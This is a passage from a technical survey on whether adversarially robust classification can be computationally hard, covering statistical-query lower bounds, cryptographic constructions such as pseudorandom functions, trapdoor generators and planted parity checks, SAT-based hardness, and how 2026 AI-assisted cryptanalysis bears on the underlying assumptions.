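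- A linear classifier without robustness is learnable in polynomial time.
- For changes of any size above ρ, an SQ learner needs at least 2^(n^c) queries to reach a robust error of 1%, where c is a positive constant. This remains true if the answers are precise to about 2^(−n^(c′γ)), for another constant c′.

No learner could get such precise answers by averaging polynomially many examples, so the theorem also covers learners with unrealistically large amounts of data. A fixed rotation of the space gives the same result for adversaries who can change every coordinate by a small amount, as in the usual attacks on images.

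The parameter γ sets the number of matching moments, p, which is about n^γ. Matching fewer moments allows a classifier that withstands larger changes, but the lower bound then holds only for less precise queries. At the extreme, the classifier withstands changes of length almost √(log n). For a million dimensions that is about 4, up to a constant factor, while a typical data point has length 1,000. Bubeck and colleagues left open how much larger the guaranteed robustness would have to be before a fast algorithm could find a classifier that withstands changes of length 1.

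### Algorithms outside the model

Bubeck and colleagues could not rule out a fast algorithm for the hidden-subspace task, as Gaussian elimination is for parities, but they thought one unlikely. The only problems they knew of with both exponential SQ lower bounds and fast algorithms reduced to linear equations over finite fields, as parity does. Their own task involves real numbers, so a fast algorithm for it "would be a remarkable breakthrough in SQ theory". They also expected nearest-neighbour classification to fail. The distances from a new point to the training points of the two classes have almost the same distribution, which suggests that the method would need exponentially many examples.

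The argument from real numbers is weaker now. In 2021, two groups independently found fast algorithms for a real-valued relative of the task: Diakonikolas and Kane, in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021), and Zadik, Song and colleagues, in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021). In the simplest case there is one hidden direction, and the coordinate of every data point along it is a whole number. The algorithm takes n + 1 points, which in n dimensions always satisfy some linear relation

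c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … = 0.

The hidden coordinates of the points must satisfy the same relation. Very few collections of small whole numbers do, because the coefficients are irregular real numbers. The LLL algorithm, a 1982 method for finding short vectors in a lattice, can find the right collection, and solving a system of linear equations then gives the hidden direction. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) proves that statistical queries fail on tasks of this kind. Some real-valued problems are therefore hard for statistical queries but easy for another method.

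The lattice method does not work on the task of Bubeck and colleagues because it needs the hidden coordinates to be almost exact. Diakonikolas and Kane's algorithm tolerates errors only if they are exponentially small in n, but Bubeck and colleagues blurred their points by 1/p, where p is a small power of n. Zadik and colleagues compare their method to Gaussian elimination, since both exploit exact algebraic structure and fail under modest noise. They also note that a noisy version of one of the problems they solve is hard if a standard assumption in lattice-based cryptography is correct.

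This suggests a rule of thumb that SQ lower bounds are trustworthy for problems that remain solvable in principle with added noise. But Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026), in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, found what may be a counterexample. Their learner must distinguish a distribution that looks the same in every direction from one that places a small share of its points on a line through the origin. They proved that the low moments of the two distributions match, which defeats methods based on averages of low-degree polynomials, and they conjecture that efficient SQ algorithms fail as well. Yet a learner can distinguish the two simply by looking for two data points on the same line through the origin, even if the points are noisy.

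The hidden subspace of Bubeck and colleagues avoids that weakness because its points are unusual in only k directions and spread out like Gaussian noise in all the others, so no small group of them stands out. Jia and Vijayaraghavan similarly contrast their problem with the search for a single hidden direction, which they say is believed to be hard.

Other restricted kinds of algorithm also fail to find a hidden direction when enough moments match. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) lists lower bounds for sum-of-squares methods, low-degree polynomial tests and polynomial threshold functions. These bounds are only partly independent evidence of hardness, since the lattice method solves the noiseless version, where the first two kinds of algorithm fail. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* (2026) uses the hidden-direction technique to prove new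 SQ bounds for learning from data with arbitrary label errors.

Wein's survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) finds SQ predictions unreliable for the exact number of examples at which a problem becomes easy. For some constraint satisfaction problems, SQ algorithms need quadratically more data than the best known algorithm. The survey describes SQ predictions as more reliable for the coarser question of whether a learning problem takes more than polynomially many examples. The theorem about the hidden subspace addresses this coarser question, so I would give it significant but not overwhelming weight.

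### Stochastic gradient descent

Most networks train on small batches of examples, and this kind of gradient descent can in theory exceed the limits on SQ algorithms. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, analysed training with batches of b examples and gradients rounded to multiples of s. If b × s² is larger than a certain logarithmic factor, training can do no more than an SQ algorithm. If b × s is below 1/8, training can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination. For s = 1/65,536 (16 bits), the imitation works for batches of up to 8,191 examples, while the SQ limit is proven only for batches of many billions.

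The imitation works because a learner can recover an exact count from a precise enough average. If it has the share of ones among 100 examples to within less than half a percentage point, it can calculate how many ones there are. It can then fix one bit after another until only one example in a batch matches, and read off that example's remaining bits. The network that does this is a circuit designed to run a chosen algorithm, and it does not resemble the networks that developers train.

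*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) stresses that the SQ model is only a heuristic guide to how ordinary networks behave. In one example, the label is a copy of one of the n input bits. A version of the SQ model predicts that the number of examples must grow polynomially with n, but stochastic gradient descent on a simple network finds the right bit after about log n examples.

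Barzilai and Shamir therefore proved a lower bound for standard stochastic gradient descent directly, without using queries. The target is sin(u · x), where x is a Gaussian point and u is an unknown vector of length √n. This function is a continuous relative of parity, and other methods can learn it efficiently. But a two-layer network of polynomial width, training on one example at a time, almost certainly makes no noticeable progress for e^(n^(1/3)) steps, which is about 10^43 steps in a million dimensions. Unless the network's weights already point nearly in the direction of u, the average gradient is exponentially small, and the randomness of the individual examples outweighs it. The weights then wander almost at random, and in high dimensions a random walk practically never lines up with one particular direction.

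The proof assumes a small learning rate and a particular loss function, and it covers ordinary learning, not robust learning. But it shows that the failure the SQ model predicts can happen to the real algorithm on a standard network. Nobody has proved the same for the hidden-subspace task.

Bubeck and colleagues called whether anything like that task occurs outside mathematics the most important question for their thesis. They chose the distributions A and B so that the moments would match, and chose the subspace at random so that nothing else would reveal it. They did not prove hardness for any natural distribution, and noted that the question is difficult even to state because researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images looks like.

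## Tasks built from cryptography

A lower bound for statistical queries does not rule out success by another kind of algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination on parities. Cryptographic proofs can rule out every efficient algorithm if a particular cipher is secure. They work by reduction, showing how to break the cipher using any efficient learner for the task.

### The eavesdropper as a learner

Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), used public-key encryption to prove that ordinary learning can be hard. In public-key encryption, Alice publishes a rule for encrypting messages and keeps a short secret, the trapdoor, that lets her decrypt them. An eavesdropper, Eve, can use the published rule to encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes, and each ciphertext paired with its message is a labelled example of the decryption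 function. If an efficient algorithm could learn that function from examples, Eve could use it to decrypt messages sent to Alice. So if the cipher is secure, no such algorithm exists.

The learning problem is still fair, because a small, fast decryption program exists and Alice has it. Kearns and Valiant contrast this with the one-time pad, where Alice and her correspondent share a table of random bits as long as all their messages combined. Eve can't decrypt those messages either, but there is no small program for her to learn.

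A toy version of the RSA cipher, adapted from an example of Servedio's, shows how a cipher becomes a learning task. Alice multiplies the primes 5 and 11 and publishes the product, 55. To encrypt a number, the sender cubes it and takes the remainder after division by 55, so 7 becomes 13 (343 is 6 × 55 + 13). To decrypt, Alice raises the ciphertext to the 27th power and again takes the remainder. She computes the exponent from her two primes, as (2 × (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) + 1)/3 = 27. When the primes have hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way to decrypt from the product alone. In the learning task, the input is the ciphertext and the label is the last bit of the message, so the input 13 has the label 1 because 7 is odd. A learner that predicts this bit only slightly better than a coin toss would break the cipher, because Alexi and colleagues had earlier shown how to turn any such advantage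 into a method for recovering the whole message.

Kearns and Valiant also wanted the function to be as simple as possible, so they added to each input the powers found by repeatedly squaring the ciphertext, here 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31 for the powers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, decryption now takes a single product, 31 × 36 × 4 × 13, whose remainder is 7. The extra numbers don't help Eve, who could have computed them herself. But they make the decryption function so simple that a Boolean formula of polynomial size can compute it, and so can a threshold circuit with a constant number of layers, which is a simple kind of neural network. If RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn either class in the PAC model, even if the algorithm is allowed to output any predictor.

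### Pseudorandom functions

Hardness results can also start from the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist. A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute, but every efficient algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to f(x). ("Negligible" means smaller than 1/n^c for every c, once n is large enough.) Multiplication of two large primes is a candidate one-way function.

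Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali proved in the 1980s that any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom function, which is a family of functions F_k with one member for each n-bit secret key k. Anyone with the key can compute F_k(x) quickly, but someone without it cannot efficiently distinguish F_k from a random function, even after seeing its values at inputs of their choice. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* gives private-key encryption as an immediate application.

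Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn almost by definition, as Valiant pointed out in the paper that introduced PAC learning. Suppose an efficient learner could predict F_k on new inputs with 60% accuracy. One could then train it on examples of an unknown function and test it on 1,000 new inputs. It would get about 600 right if the function is F_k, but about 500 if the values are coin tosses, because the values it has seen then contain no information about the others. These counts would typically vary by only about 16 by chance, so the test would distinguish F_k from a random function, which no efficient test can do if F_k is pseudorandom.

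The data are still sufficient. 128-bit keys give 2^128 candidate functions, and by the counting formula for PAC learning, about 9,300 examples are enough to determine one to within 1% error with 99% confidence.

Letting the learner choose which inputs to have labelled does not help either, since the definition of a pseudorandom function already allows for it. Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, extended Kearns and Valiant's results on formulas and threshold circuits to such learners. Every secure encryption scheme leads to some hard learning problem, according to *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016), but it is much less clear how to get an encryption scheme from an arbitrary hard learning problem.

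### A generator with a trapdoor

In all these problems even ordinary learning is hard. For a computational gap that is specific to robustness, ordinary learning has to be easy, and someone who knows the secret must be able to classify perturbed inputs efficiently. In their follow-up paper, Bubeck and colleagues made ordinary learning easy by adding a coordinate that contains the label and that an adversary can overwrite, as in their statistical-query task. They built the two classes with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. One class consists of strings from the generator and the other of random strings. Once the adversary has set the extra bit to 0 everywhere, a classifier has to tell the generator's strings from the random ones.

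The generator, due to Blum, Blum and Shub, has a trapdoor. It works with remainders after division by N, the product of two secret primes. In the form that Degwekar and colleagues describe, it starts from a random number and squares it repeatedly. It outputs one bit of each result, such as the last bit, except for the final result, which it outputs in full. For example, if the primes are 7 and 11, N is 77. Starting from 2, repeated squaring gives the remainders 4, 16, 25 and 9, so the output is the bits 0, 0, 1 followed by the number 9.

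Someone who knows the two primes can run the generator backward. Modulo 77, the number 9 has four square roots, but only one of them, 25, is itself a square. In the same way, 25 leads back to 16, and 16 to 4. The last bits of 4, 16 and 25 are 0, 0 and 1, which match the output, so the string probably came from the generator. A random string would pass this check with probability about 1/32, and for longer outputs the probability is tiny. Nobody knows an efficient way to take the square roots without the primes. The formal assumption is that recognising squares modulo N is hard.

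A classifier that withstands changes to a constant share of the bits does exist, because the generator has so few outputs that a random string is almost never near one. Bubeck and colleagues concluded that the task has an efficient classifier of this kind, but Degwekar and colleagues noticed that the trapdoor check only works on intact outputs. It is particularly sensitive to changes in the number at the end, because the whole backward computation starts from that number. To allow for flipped bits, the classifier has to undo every combination of flips and run the check each time. For a string of 1,000 bits, there are about 500,000 ways to flip two, which is manageable, but about 10^13 ways to flip five and 10^23 ways to flip ten. The running time is therefore polynomial only if the number of flips is a fixed constant.

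### A pseudorandom function inside an error-correcting code

Degwekar and colleagues removed this weakness with an error-correcting code. Such a code consists of two efficient algorithms. One turns a message into a longer, redundant string, and the other recovers the message even after an adversary has changed a certain share of that string. Their task uses a pseudorandom function F_k with a random key k:

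- An example of class 0 is the bit 0, followed by the encoding of x and F_k(x), for a random x.
- An example of class 1 is the bit 1, followed by the encoding of x and the opposite of F_k(x).

Take an input x of four bits and a code that repeats each bit three times. Let x be 1011, and suppose F_k(1011) = 0. In class 0 the message is 10110, and the full example is

0 111 000 111 111 000.

In class 1 the message is 10111, and the example is

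1 111 000 111 111 111.

An adversary can change the opening bit of the first example to 1 and flip a bit in the last block, which gives 1 111 000 111 111 010. A classifier that reads only the opening bit then answers 1. The robust classifier ignores that bit and takes a majority vote in each block, which recovers the message 10110. It splits the message into 1011 and 0 and uses the key to compute F_k(1011) = 0. This matches the message's last bit, so the classifier correctly answers 0.

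The learner can also use the code to decode its training examples and recover F_k(x) for every x they contain. The toy case has only 16 inputs, and about 50 examples will usually include them all. With 128-bit inputs, a new example almost certainly contains an x that was not in the training data. If the adversary has overwritten the first bit, the learner must then predict F_k(x) to find the class, and no efficient learner does this noticeably better than chance.

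The repetition code is a poor choice for larger inputs. Two flips in the same block make the majority vote wrong, so the code guarantees recovery from only one flip in 15 bits. More repetitions would not help much, because the code can still only guarantee recovery when less than a tenth of the bits are flipped for five-bit messages, and that share shrinks as messages get longer. Better codes spread the information about each message bit over the whole string. Degwekar and colleagues used a code that tolerates changes to any eighth of the bits, with output only a constant factor longer than the message. They note that other codes tolerate changes to nearly a quarter.

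This is the strongest of the three constructions in two respects, since its efficient classifier withstands far larger changes than the others and its proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. It is also the most artificial, because the underlying classification problem is hard even without an adversary and only the first bit makes it look easy.

### Learning parity with noise

A third task, which has no such bit, relies on learning parity with noise (LPN), the problem of finding a secret parity function on n bits from random examples when a small share r of the labels is wrong. Gaussian elimination can find the function if n randomly picked examples all have correct labels, which happens often enough to be practical when r is below about (log n)/n. For n = 1,000,000 and r = 0.1%, the chance is less than 10^(−434). When a constant share of the labels is wrong, the fastest known algorithm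 takes time of about 2^(n/log n), which is hardly better than trying all 2^n parities.

Degwekar and colleagues' task uses strings of 8n bits, where I again take n to be a million. A parity check requires an even number of ones in a certain set of positions. Class 0 contains all strings that satisfy two million fixed parity checks, and class 1 contains the same strings with every bit flipped.

Ordinary classification takes only linear algebra. From enough examples of class 0, a learner can work out exactly which strings satisfy all the checks. It can also produce new examples, because adding two strings of class 0 bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives another string of class 0. After about six million examples, the learner can sample from both classes as well as the original source can.

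The checks that it finds in this way are useless against an adversary. A typical check involves about half of all positions, so a few random flips turn its result into a coin toss. But whoever designed the task has planted a million special checks, each a combination of the original ones, that involve only 331 positions apiece. These make a robust classifier possible:

1. An intact string of class 0 satisfies every special check. An intact string of class 1 violates every one, because flipping an odd number of bits changes their parity.
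2. Suppose an adversary flips up to 1,000 bits, the square root of n. Each position occurs in at most 331 special checks, so at most 331,000 results change.
3. A string of class 0 therefore still satisfies at least 669,000 of the million special checks, and a string of class 1 satisfies at most 331,000. The classifier only has to see which outcome is in the majority.

The adversary in the hardness proof flips 331 random positions. If LPN is hard, no efficient algorithm can tell the collection of checks with a planted secret from a completely random one. For a random collection, the same assumption implies that a string of class 0 with 331 random flips looks like a uniformly random string. Flipping every bit of a uniformly random string leaves it uniformly random, so class 1 looks the same. Alekhnovich used this argument in 2003 to prove that an encryption scheme is secure.

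The learner can't find the robust classifier even though it knows where the data come from and can generate all the examples it wants. The tradeoff is a smaller tolerance of 1,000 flips in eight million bits, although a classifier with unlimited time could withstand flips in a constant share of them. The task also has to be very large, because with n = 10,000 the special checks would involve only 31 positions each, and a learner could find them by linear algebra and a little guessing.

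Degwekar and colleagues built a similar task from the learning with errors problem, which resembles LPN but uses whole numbers modulo q instead of bits. In this task, the adversary may change every coordinate of the input by a small amount.

### What the secret contributes

These proofs cover neural networks of every architecture, nearest-neighbour methods, lattice methods and algorithms not yet invented. A better training method will not solve the tasks unless it also breaks the cryptography. In this respect, the proofs are much stronger evidence than the statistical-query bound.

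These results are no stronger as evidence about photographs or text. In each task, someone drew a secret at random and built the data around it. For any fixed secret, a program that already contains it trivially succeeds. The theorems rule out only a single learner that works for most secrets, so they do not apply to a learner with the right prior knowledge. A real task would have this form only if its robust classifier depended on something like a key, which the data determine but no efficient method can extract from them. Degwekar and colleagues would find that very surprising, partly because they proved that any such task yields a one-way function.

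### Robust classifiers that are too slow to run

A small change to the construction with the error-correcting code moves it from World 4 to World 2, where robust classifiers exist but none is efficient. Degwekar and colleagues replaced F_k with a function g that no efficient algorithm can compute noticeably better than by guessing. Most functions from n bits to one bit have this property because there are far more functions than efficient algorithms, so the result needs no unproven assumption. A classifier with unlimited time can decode the message, compute g(x) and compare, but an efficient one can do little better than guess g(x) after decoding.

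The case of g differs from a training gap, which a single large computation could close. With a pseudorandom function, an enormous search could find the key once, and the resulting classifier would then be fast on every input. Someone who knows the key could also supply it directly. With g there is no key to find, and the classifier has to repeat the enormous computation for every input. No improvement in training can help, because the efficient model that training is supposed to find does not exist.

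One objection to this task is that nobody could generate its examples efficiently, since that also requires computing g. Degwekar and colleagues therefore gave a second version that uses a one-way function f with a unique inverse for every output. The data source picks a random x and encodes f(x) together with a particular bit b(x) or its opposite. This is easy because f(x) and b(x) can be computed efficiently from x. The classifier gets only f(x), and predicting b(x) from f(x) is infeasible. This version does depend on a cryptographic assumption.

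The size of the perturbations can also affect whether an efficient robust classifier exists. In a variant of the parity-check task with more checks, a robust classifier exists even if the adversary may flip a tenth of all bits. Degwekar and colleagues conjecture that no secret helps at this noise level, so that even a designer with unlimited time to study the checks could not find an efficient robust classifier.

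### Hardness as a defence

So far the computational limits have applied to the learner or the classifier, but they can also apply to the adversary. Robust error counts every example that has a harmful perturbation, even if nobody could ever find one. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) constructed tasks where excluding the examples whose harmful perturbations can't be found changes the error drastically.

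Garg and colleagues start with any classification task and a fragile classifier for it, and attach a digital signature to every input. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can verify with a public key. The new classifier first verifies the signature. If it is valid, the new classifier gives the old classifier's answer; otherwise it reports tampering. An adversary who alters the input now also has to forge a signature for the altered version. Because the public key comes with each example, the adversary might try to replace it with their own. To prevent this, they store the public key in an error-correcting code, so that replacing it would take more changes than the adversary is allowed to make.

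Suppose the old classifier is wrong on 5% of unaltered inputs and on 90% of inputs under attack. An efficient adversary can raise the new classifier's error above 5% only by a negligible amount. An adversary with unlimited time can still reach 90% by finding a harmful change to the input and trying all possible signatures. Since signatures are short, replacing one changes only a few more bits.

In this construction, the classifier succeeds if it reports tampering. That isn't always acceptable, because a car reading a traffic sign, for example, has to decide what the sign says. Garg and colleagues therefore built another task in which the classifier always gives a label. Class 1 examples contain many copies of a valid signature, class 0 examples contain many copies of an invalid one, and the classifier answers 1 if it finds at least one valid copy. An efficient adversary can't destroy all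 the valid copies with the changes allowed, and it can't forge a new one. An adversary with unlimited computing power can forge a valid signature and so make every class 0 example look like class 1.

Garg and colleagues also applied the signature method to tasks where robust learning is hard, such as those of Degwekar and colleagues. In the resulting tasks, no efficient learner can produce a classifier that withstands adversaries with unlimited computing power, but there is a classifier that withstands all efficient adversaries. The signatures are essential because harmful perturbations are easy to find in the original tasks, where the adversary only has to overwrite one bit or flip a few at random.

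For this protection, someone trustworthy must sign the inputs before the adversary gets hold of them, and nobody can do that for the scene in front of a street camera. The protection also cannot work for every kind of data. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, who co-wrote the paper, had proved earlier that if the coordinates of the inputs are statistically independent, an efficient adversary can find harmful changes to a small share of them. The pixels of an image are far from independent, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether image classifiers could get a similar protection.

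## Whether such gaps occur in natural tasks

Every task with a proven computational gap contains a planted secret. Degwekar and colleagues asked what would follow if a natural task had such a gap, to judge whether this is possible.

### From a hard task to a one-way function

Degwekar and colleagues proved that one-way functions exist if some task with two classes meets two conditions. First, the task has a robust classifier that is right on at least 90% of the examples in each class, whatever perturbation the adversary chooses. Second, a single efficient adversary can perturb the examples so that every efficiently learned classifier is right at most 60% of the time.

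The proof compares the two classes after the adversary has perturbed them. The robust classifier outputs "class 1" on at least 90% of the perturbed examples of class 1 and at most 10% of those of class 0, so the two distributions must be far apart. But an efficient algorithm that is right only 60% of the time outputs "class 1" 20 percentage points more often on one class than on the other. For example, in the task built from a pseudorandom function and an error-correcting code, the adversary sets the first bit to 0. The two perturbed classes then have no string in common, but no efficient algorithm can tell them apart without the key.

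A pair of distributions like this yields a one-way function, namely the program that generates a perturbed example from a class and some random bits. The program is easy to run forward, but an algorithm that could run it backward would recover the class, because most perturbed examples are much more likely under one class than under the other. No efficient algorithm can tell the classes apart, so none can run the program backward. The argument requires a fast program that generates the data, so for photographs one has to assume that such a program could simulate the camera and the scene.

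The exact percentages matter little. A task where 99% robust accuracy is possible but efficient learners reach only 80% would also give a one-way function.

Some tasks would come close to giving public-key encryption as well. Suppose anyone can generate new examples of both classes, as image generators can for cats and dogs. Someone could then send Alice a 0 by generating a picture of a cat and applying the adversary's perturbation, or a 1 by doing the same with a dog. Only Alice, who has the robust classifier, could read the message. This falls short of public-key encryption because Alice would need a way to produce the task together with its robust classifier, which she can't do if the task is a natural one.

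Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if classifying images gave rise to cryptography. They therefore suggest the optimistic reading that robust classifiers for natural tasks can be found efficiently whenever they exist, and "we just haven't figured out the right algorithm yet". Natural tasks would then belong to World 5. The distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated visitors are a loose precedent. People could read them, but programs couldn't until learning methods improved.

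### How much the argument rules out

Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, so the theorem alone does not rule out such gaps. The optimistic reading also assumes that natural data are unlikely to contain a one-way function by accident.

That premise is plausible for photographs but not obvious in general, because cryptographers did not invent most of their hard problems. Mathematicians tried to factor large numbers long before anyone based a cipher on factoring. Degwekar and colleagues consider their parity-check task fairly natural because recognising noisy codewords also arises in other contexts.

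Statistics has similar examples. In one, each pair of people in a random network of a million are friends with probability 1/2, and 100 of the people are then all made friends with one another. The largest such group that arises by chance has fewer than 40 members, so an exhaustive search would find the planted one. The standard fast methods need a planted group of roughly 1,000, and researchers have long suspected that no fast method can do much better. But the 100 people in this example have nothing else in common, whereas in a real network they might work for the same company or live in the same town, and a learner could use that to find them. Real data usually contain many such clues, which is probably the best reason to doubt that finding a robust classifier from them is as hard as finding a cipher's key.

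The premise fails when somebody has deliberately put cryptography into the data. For instance, web text includes encrypted messages, and a language model trained on them won't learn to decrypt them, although a short program with the right key could.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem requires a single adversary that defeats every efficient learner. Real attackers usually tailor their perturbations to the model they are attacking. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether a task yields a one-way function if every efficient learner can be defeated, but only by different adversaries. They can combine these adversaries into one that defeats all learners with running time up to T, but it may need more time than T. The program that generates perturbed examples is then slower than the algorithms it fools, which is not enough for a one-way function. Image classification could therefore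 be hard to learn robustly against the tailored attacks that matter to developers, without yielding any cryptography.

Polynomial time is also a coarse measure, as Degwekar and colleagues warn. If robust training took a million times as much compute as ordinary training, few developers could afford it, but theorists would still call it efficient. The theorem makes one extreme kind of gap look unlikely in natural tasks, but it doesn't rule out a gap like this one.

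### Hard learning without cryptography

Learning can be hard for reasons other than cryptography, though the converse theorem might suggest otherwise. The hardness results for improper learners that Servedio surveys all rest on average-case assumptions. In 2008, Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that the usual kinds of reduction can't derive such results from NP-hardness alone unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this barrier and derives hardness for improper learners from NP-hardness by limiting the number of examples the learner receives.

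The learning problem hides the solution to a logical formula. Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables makes a given formula true. SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, so an efficient algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in NP.

Blanc and colleagues define one target function for each formula. Each function takes a formula and a position as input. If the input formula is the one the function was defined for, the function returns the bit at that position in an encoded solution to the formula. Otherwise it returns 0. The encoding is an error-correcting code, so most of its bits are enough to recover the whole solution.

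A single useful example reveals which formula the target belongs to, because the input includes the formula. A learner with unlimited time can then solve the formula and predict every label. The class has VC dimension 1, and a constant number of examples is enough to learn it. A learner with limited time can instead collect examples until it has seen most of the encoded bits, and then decode them. This is fast, but it requires a number of examples proportional to n.

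Could a fast learner manage with far fewer? Suppose one needed only 20 examples. Then anyone could use it to solve a formula:

1. Write down 20 inputs that contain the formula, with random positions.
2. Try all 2^20 ways of labelling them, about a million, and run the learner on each.
3. Decode the function that the learner outputs, and check whether the result makes the formula true.

If the formula has a solution, one of the million labellings is correct, and the learner will probably find that solution when given the correct labelling. With c × log₂ n examples there are n^c labellings, which is polynomial in n. So if no efficient algorithm, even a randomised one, solves SAT, no efficient learner can succeed with a number of examples proportional to log n.

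Blanc and colleagues also proved a sharper version, in which a learner needs exponential time unless the number of examples is at least some fixed fraction of n. The proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in a form that allows for randomised algorithms, but that hypothesis was refuted in October 2026. Besides OpenAI's proof of the refutation, Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input, and a formal version of the result in the proof checker Lean.

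Much of the sharper version may still hold in a weaker form, because the general theorem applies to whatever running time t SAT requires. For instance, if the fastest SAT algorithm took 2^(√n) steps, on the order of √n examples would still be too few for fast learning.

Learning can therefore be computationally hard even if one-way functions don't exist. If every cipher were breakable, SAT could still be hard in the worst case, and in that case fast learners for this class would need far more data than slow ones. This is consistent with the converse theorem because Degwekar and colleagues consider tasks that an efficient process draws at random, while the result of Blanc and colleagues requires only that hard formulas exist, even if no efficient process can find them.

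The gap here is milder than in World 4 because more data closes it, and it concerns ordinary learning of an artificial class. But it makes experiments harder to interpret. In this class a single useful example contains all the information, and more examples only reduce the computation needed. So when additional data makes a model more robust, the smaller dataset may already have contained enough information.

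### The assumptions in late 2026

AI systems attacked a good deal of cryptography during 2026. An attack makes one of the constructed tasks easy only if it runs in polynomial time. A faster attack that still takes more than polynomial time only means the task must be larger to be equally hard.

Factoring has so far remained hard. AI helped to factor two challenge numbers, RSA-260 and RSA-896, which have 260 and 270 digits, but Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* attributes this to brute computing effort, not new mathematics. The RSA keys in common use are much longer, at 617 digits. Rumours spread in late November that AI had broken RSA, but Martin (2026) called them false in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

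The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed days later, on 5 December, are harder to assess because their joint statement doesn't name the algorithms. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, reports that one cryptographer suspects 256-bit elliptic curves, because the US National Security Agency wants organisations to check for them but still allows RSA during the move to newer standards. That evidence is indirect, and the assumption that factoring is hard, which a large quantum computer would break in any case, is now the least secure of those behind the constructed tasks.

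Lattice problems, which include learning with errors (LWE), received the most attention. Anthropic's internal model found a quantum algorithm for some lattices with a regular algebraic structure that runs in about n^(log n) time, only slightly more than polynomial. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the current standards in this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

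The LWE task of Degwekar and colleagues uses lattices without this structure. Anthropic reported no better attack on these, classical or quantum, which the Cryptography Incident Review Group regards as meaningful evidence that they are secure. The best result for attackers is *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026), which solves unstructured LWE in time of about 2^(n/ln ln n) for certain sizes of the modulus and the errors. This is still very far from polynomial, since ln ln n is only 2.6 when n is a million.

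Other attacks also depended on special structure. Claude Mythos Preview recovered a key of HAWK-256, a small test version of a lattice signature scheme, in under four hours by exploiting a symmetry in its lattice. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the attack does not extend to lattice cryptography in general. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation that ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, turns the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis into an attack on structured LWE. That attack could be useful only at astronomical sizes.

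Nobody appears to have published a comparable advance against learning parity with noise (LPN) in 2026. The nearest result concerns Classic McEliece, an encryption scheme that also relies on error-correcting codes. Ivezic (2026), in *Classic McEliece*, reports that researchers now estimate that recovering its keys takes less computation than its claimed security level implies, though no practical attack exists. This result does not carry over directly to LPN, because a McEliece key describes the hidden structure of a special code and LPN concerns random codes.

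The parity-check task needs a relatively strong form of the LPN assumption, in which LPN is hard even when only about one label in √n is wrong. Cryptographers can build public-key encryption from LPN at this noise level. LPN is harder when a constant fraction of the labels is wrong, but cryptographers only know how to build weaker tools from that version, such as shared-key encryption.

Ciphers can also fail when the problem they are based on is hard. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find flaws in eight published constructions. Each flaw was in what the designers had built on top of the hardness assumption. The learning tasks are less likely to have such flaws because their proofs are short, but the weakness in the trapdoor generator's robust classifier shows that they still can.

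### What each task depends on

| Task | What its hardness rests on | What would make it easy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden subspace | A proof that covers only statistical query algorithms | A fast algorithm of another kind |
| Generator with a trapdoor | Factoring | Fast factoring |
| Pseudorandom function inside a code | The existence of any one-way function | The failure of every one-way function |
| Planted parity checks | LPN with few errors | A fast algorithm for LPN |
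| The same idea with whole numbers | LWE | A fast algorithm for LWE |
| Encoded solutions of formulas | The worst-case hardness of SAT | A fast algorithm for SAT, or more examples |

The pseudorandom function task is the most secure of the cryptographic tasks, because if its function were broken, a designer could build another from any unbroken one-way function. Breaking only one of factoring, LPN or LWE would therefore leave this task hard, and would not directly affect the tasks that rest on the other two. If P equaled NP, all the cryptographic tasks in the table would be easy.

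If the LPN and LWE assumptions both proved false, the examples lost would include the two tasks that Degwekar and colleagues consider the most natural, but the more artificial pseudorandom-function task would remain.

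## Linear classifiers: where robust training is fast and where it is hard

A halfspace, or linear classifier, is much simpler than the constructed tasks and involves no planted secret. It is also the classifier for which theorists best understand how much computation robust learning takes. They have found fast algorithms for some versions of the problem and proved that others are hard.

A halfspace is a linear classifier that multiplies each of the d coordinates of an input x by a weight and adds the results. It outputs +1 if the sum, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, is positive and −1 otherwise.

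### Robustness as a margin

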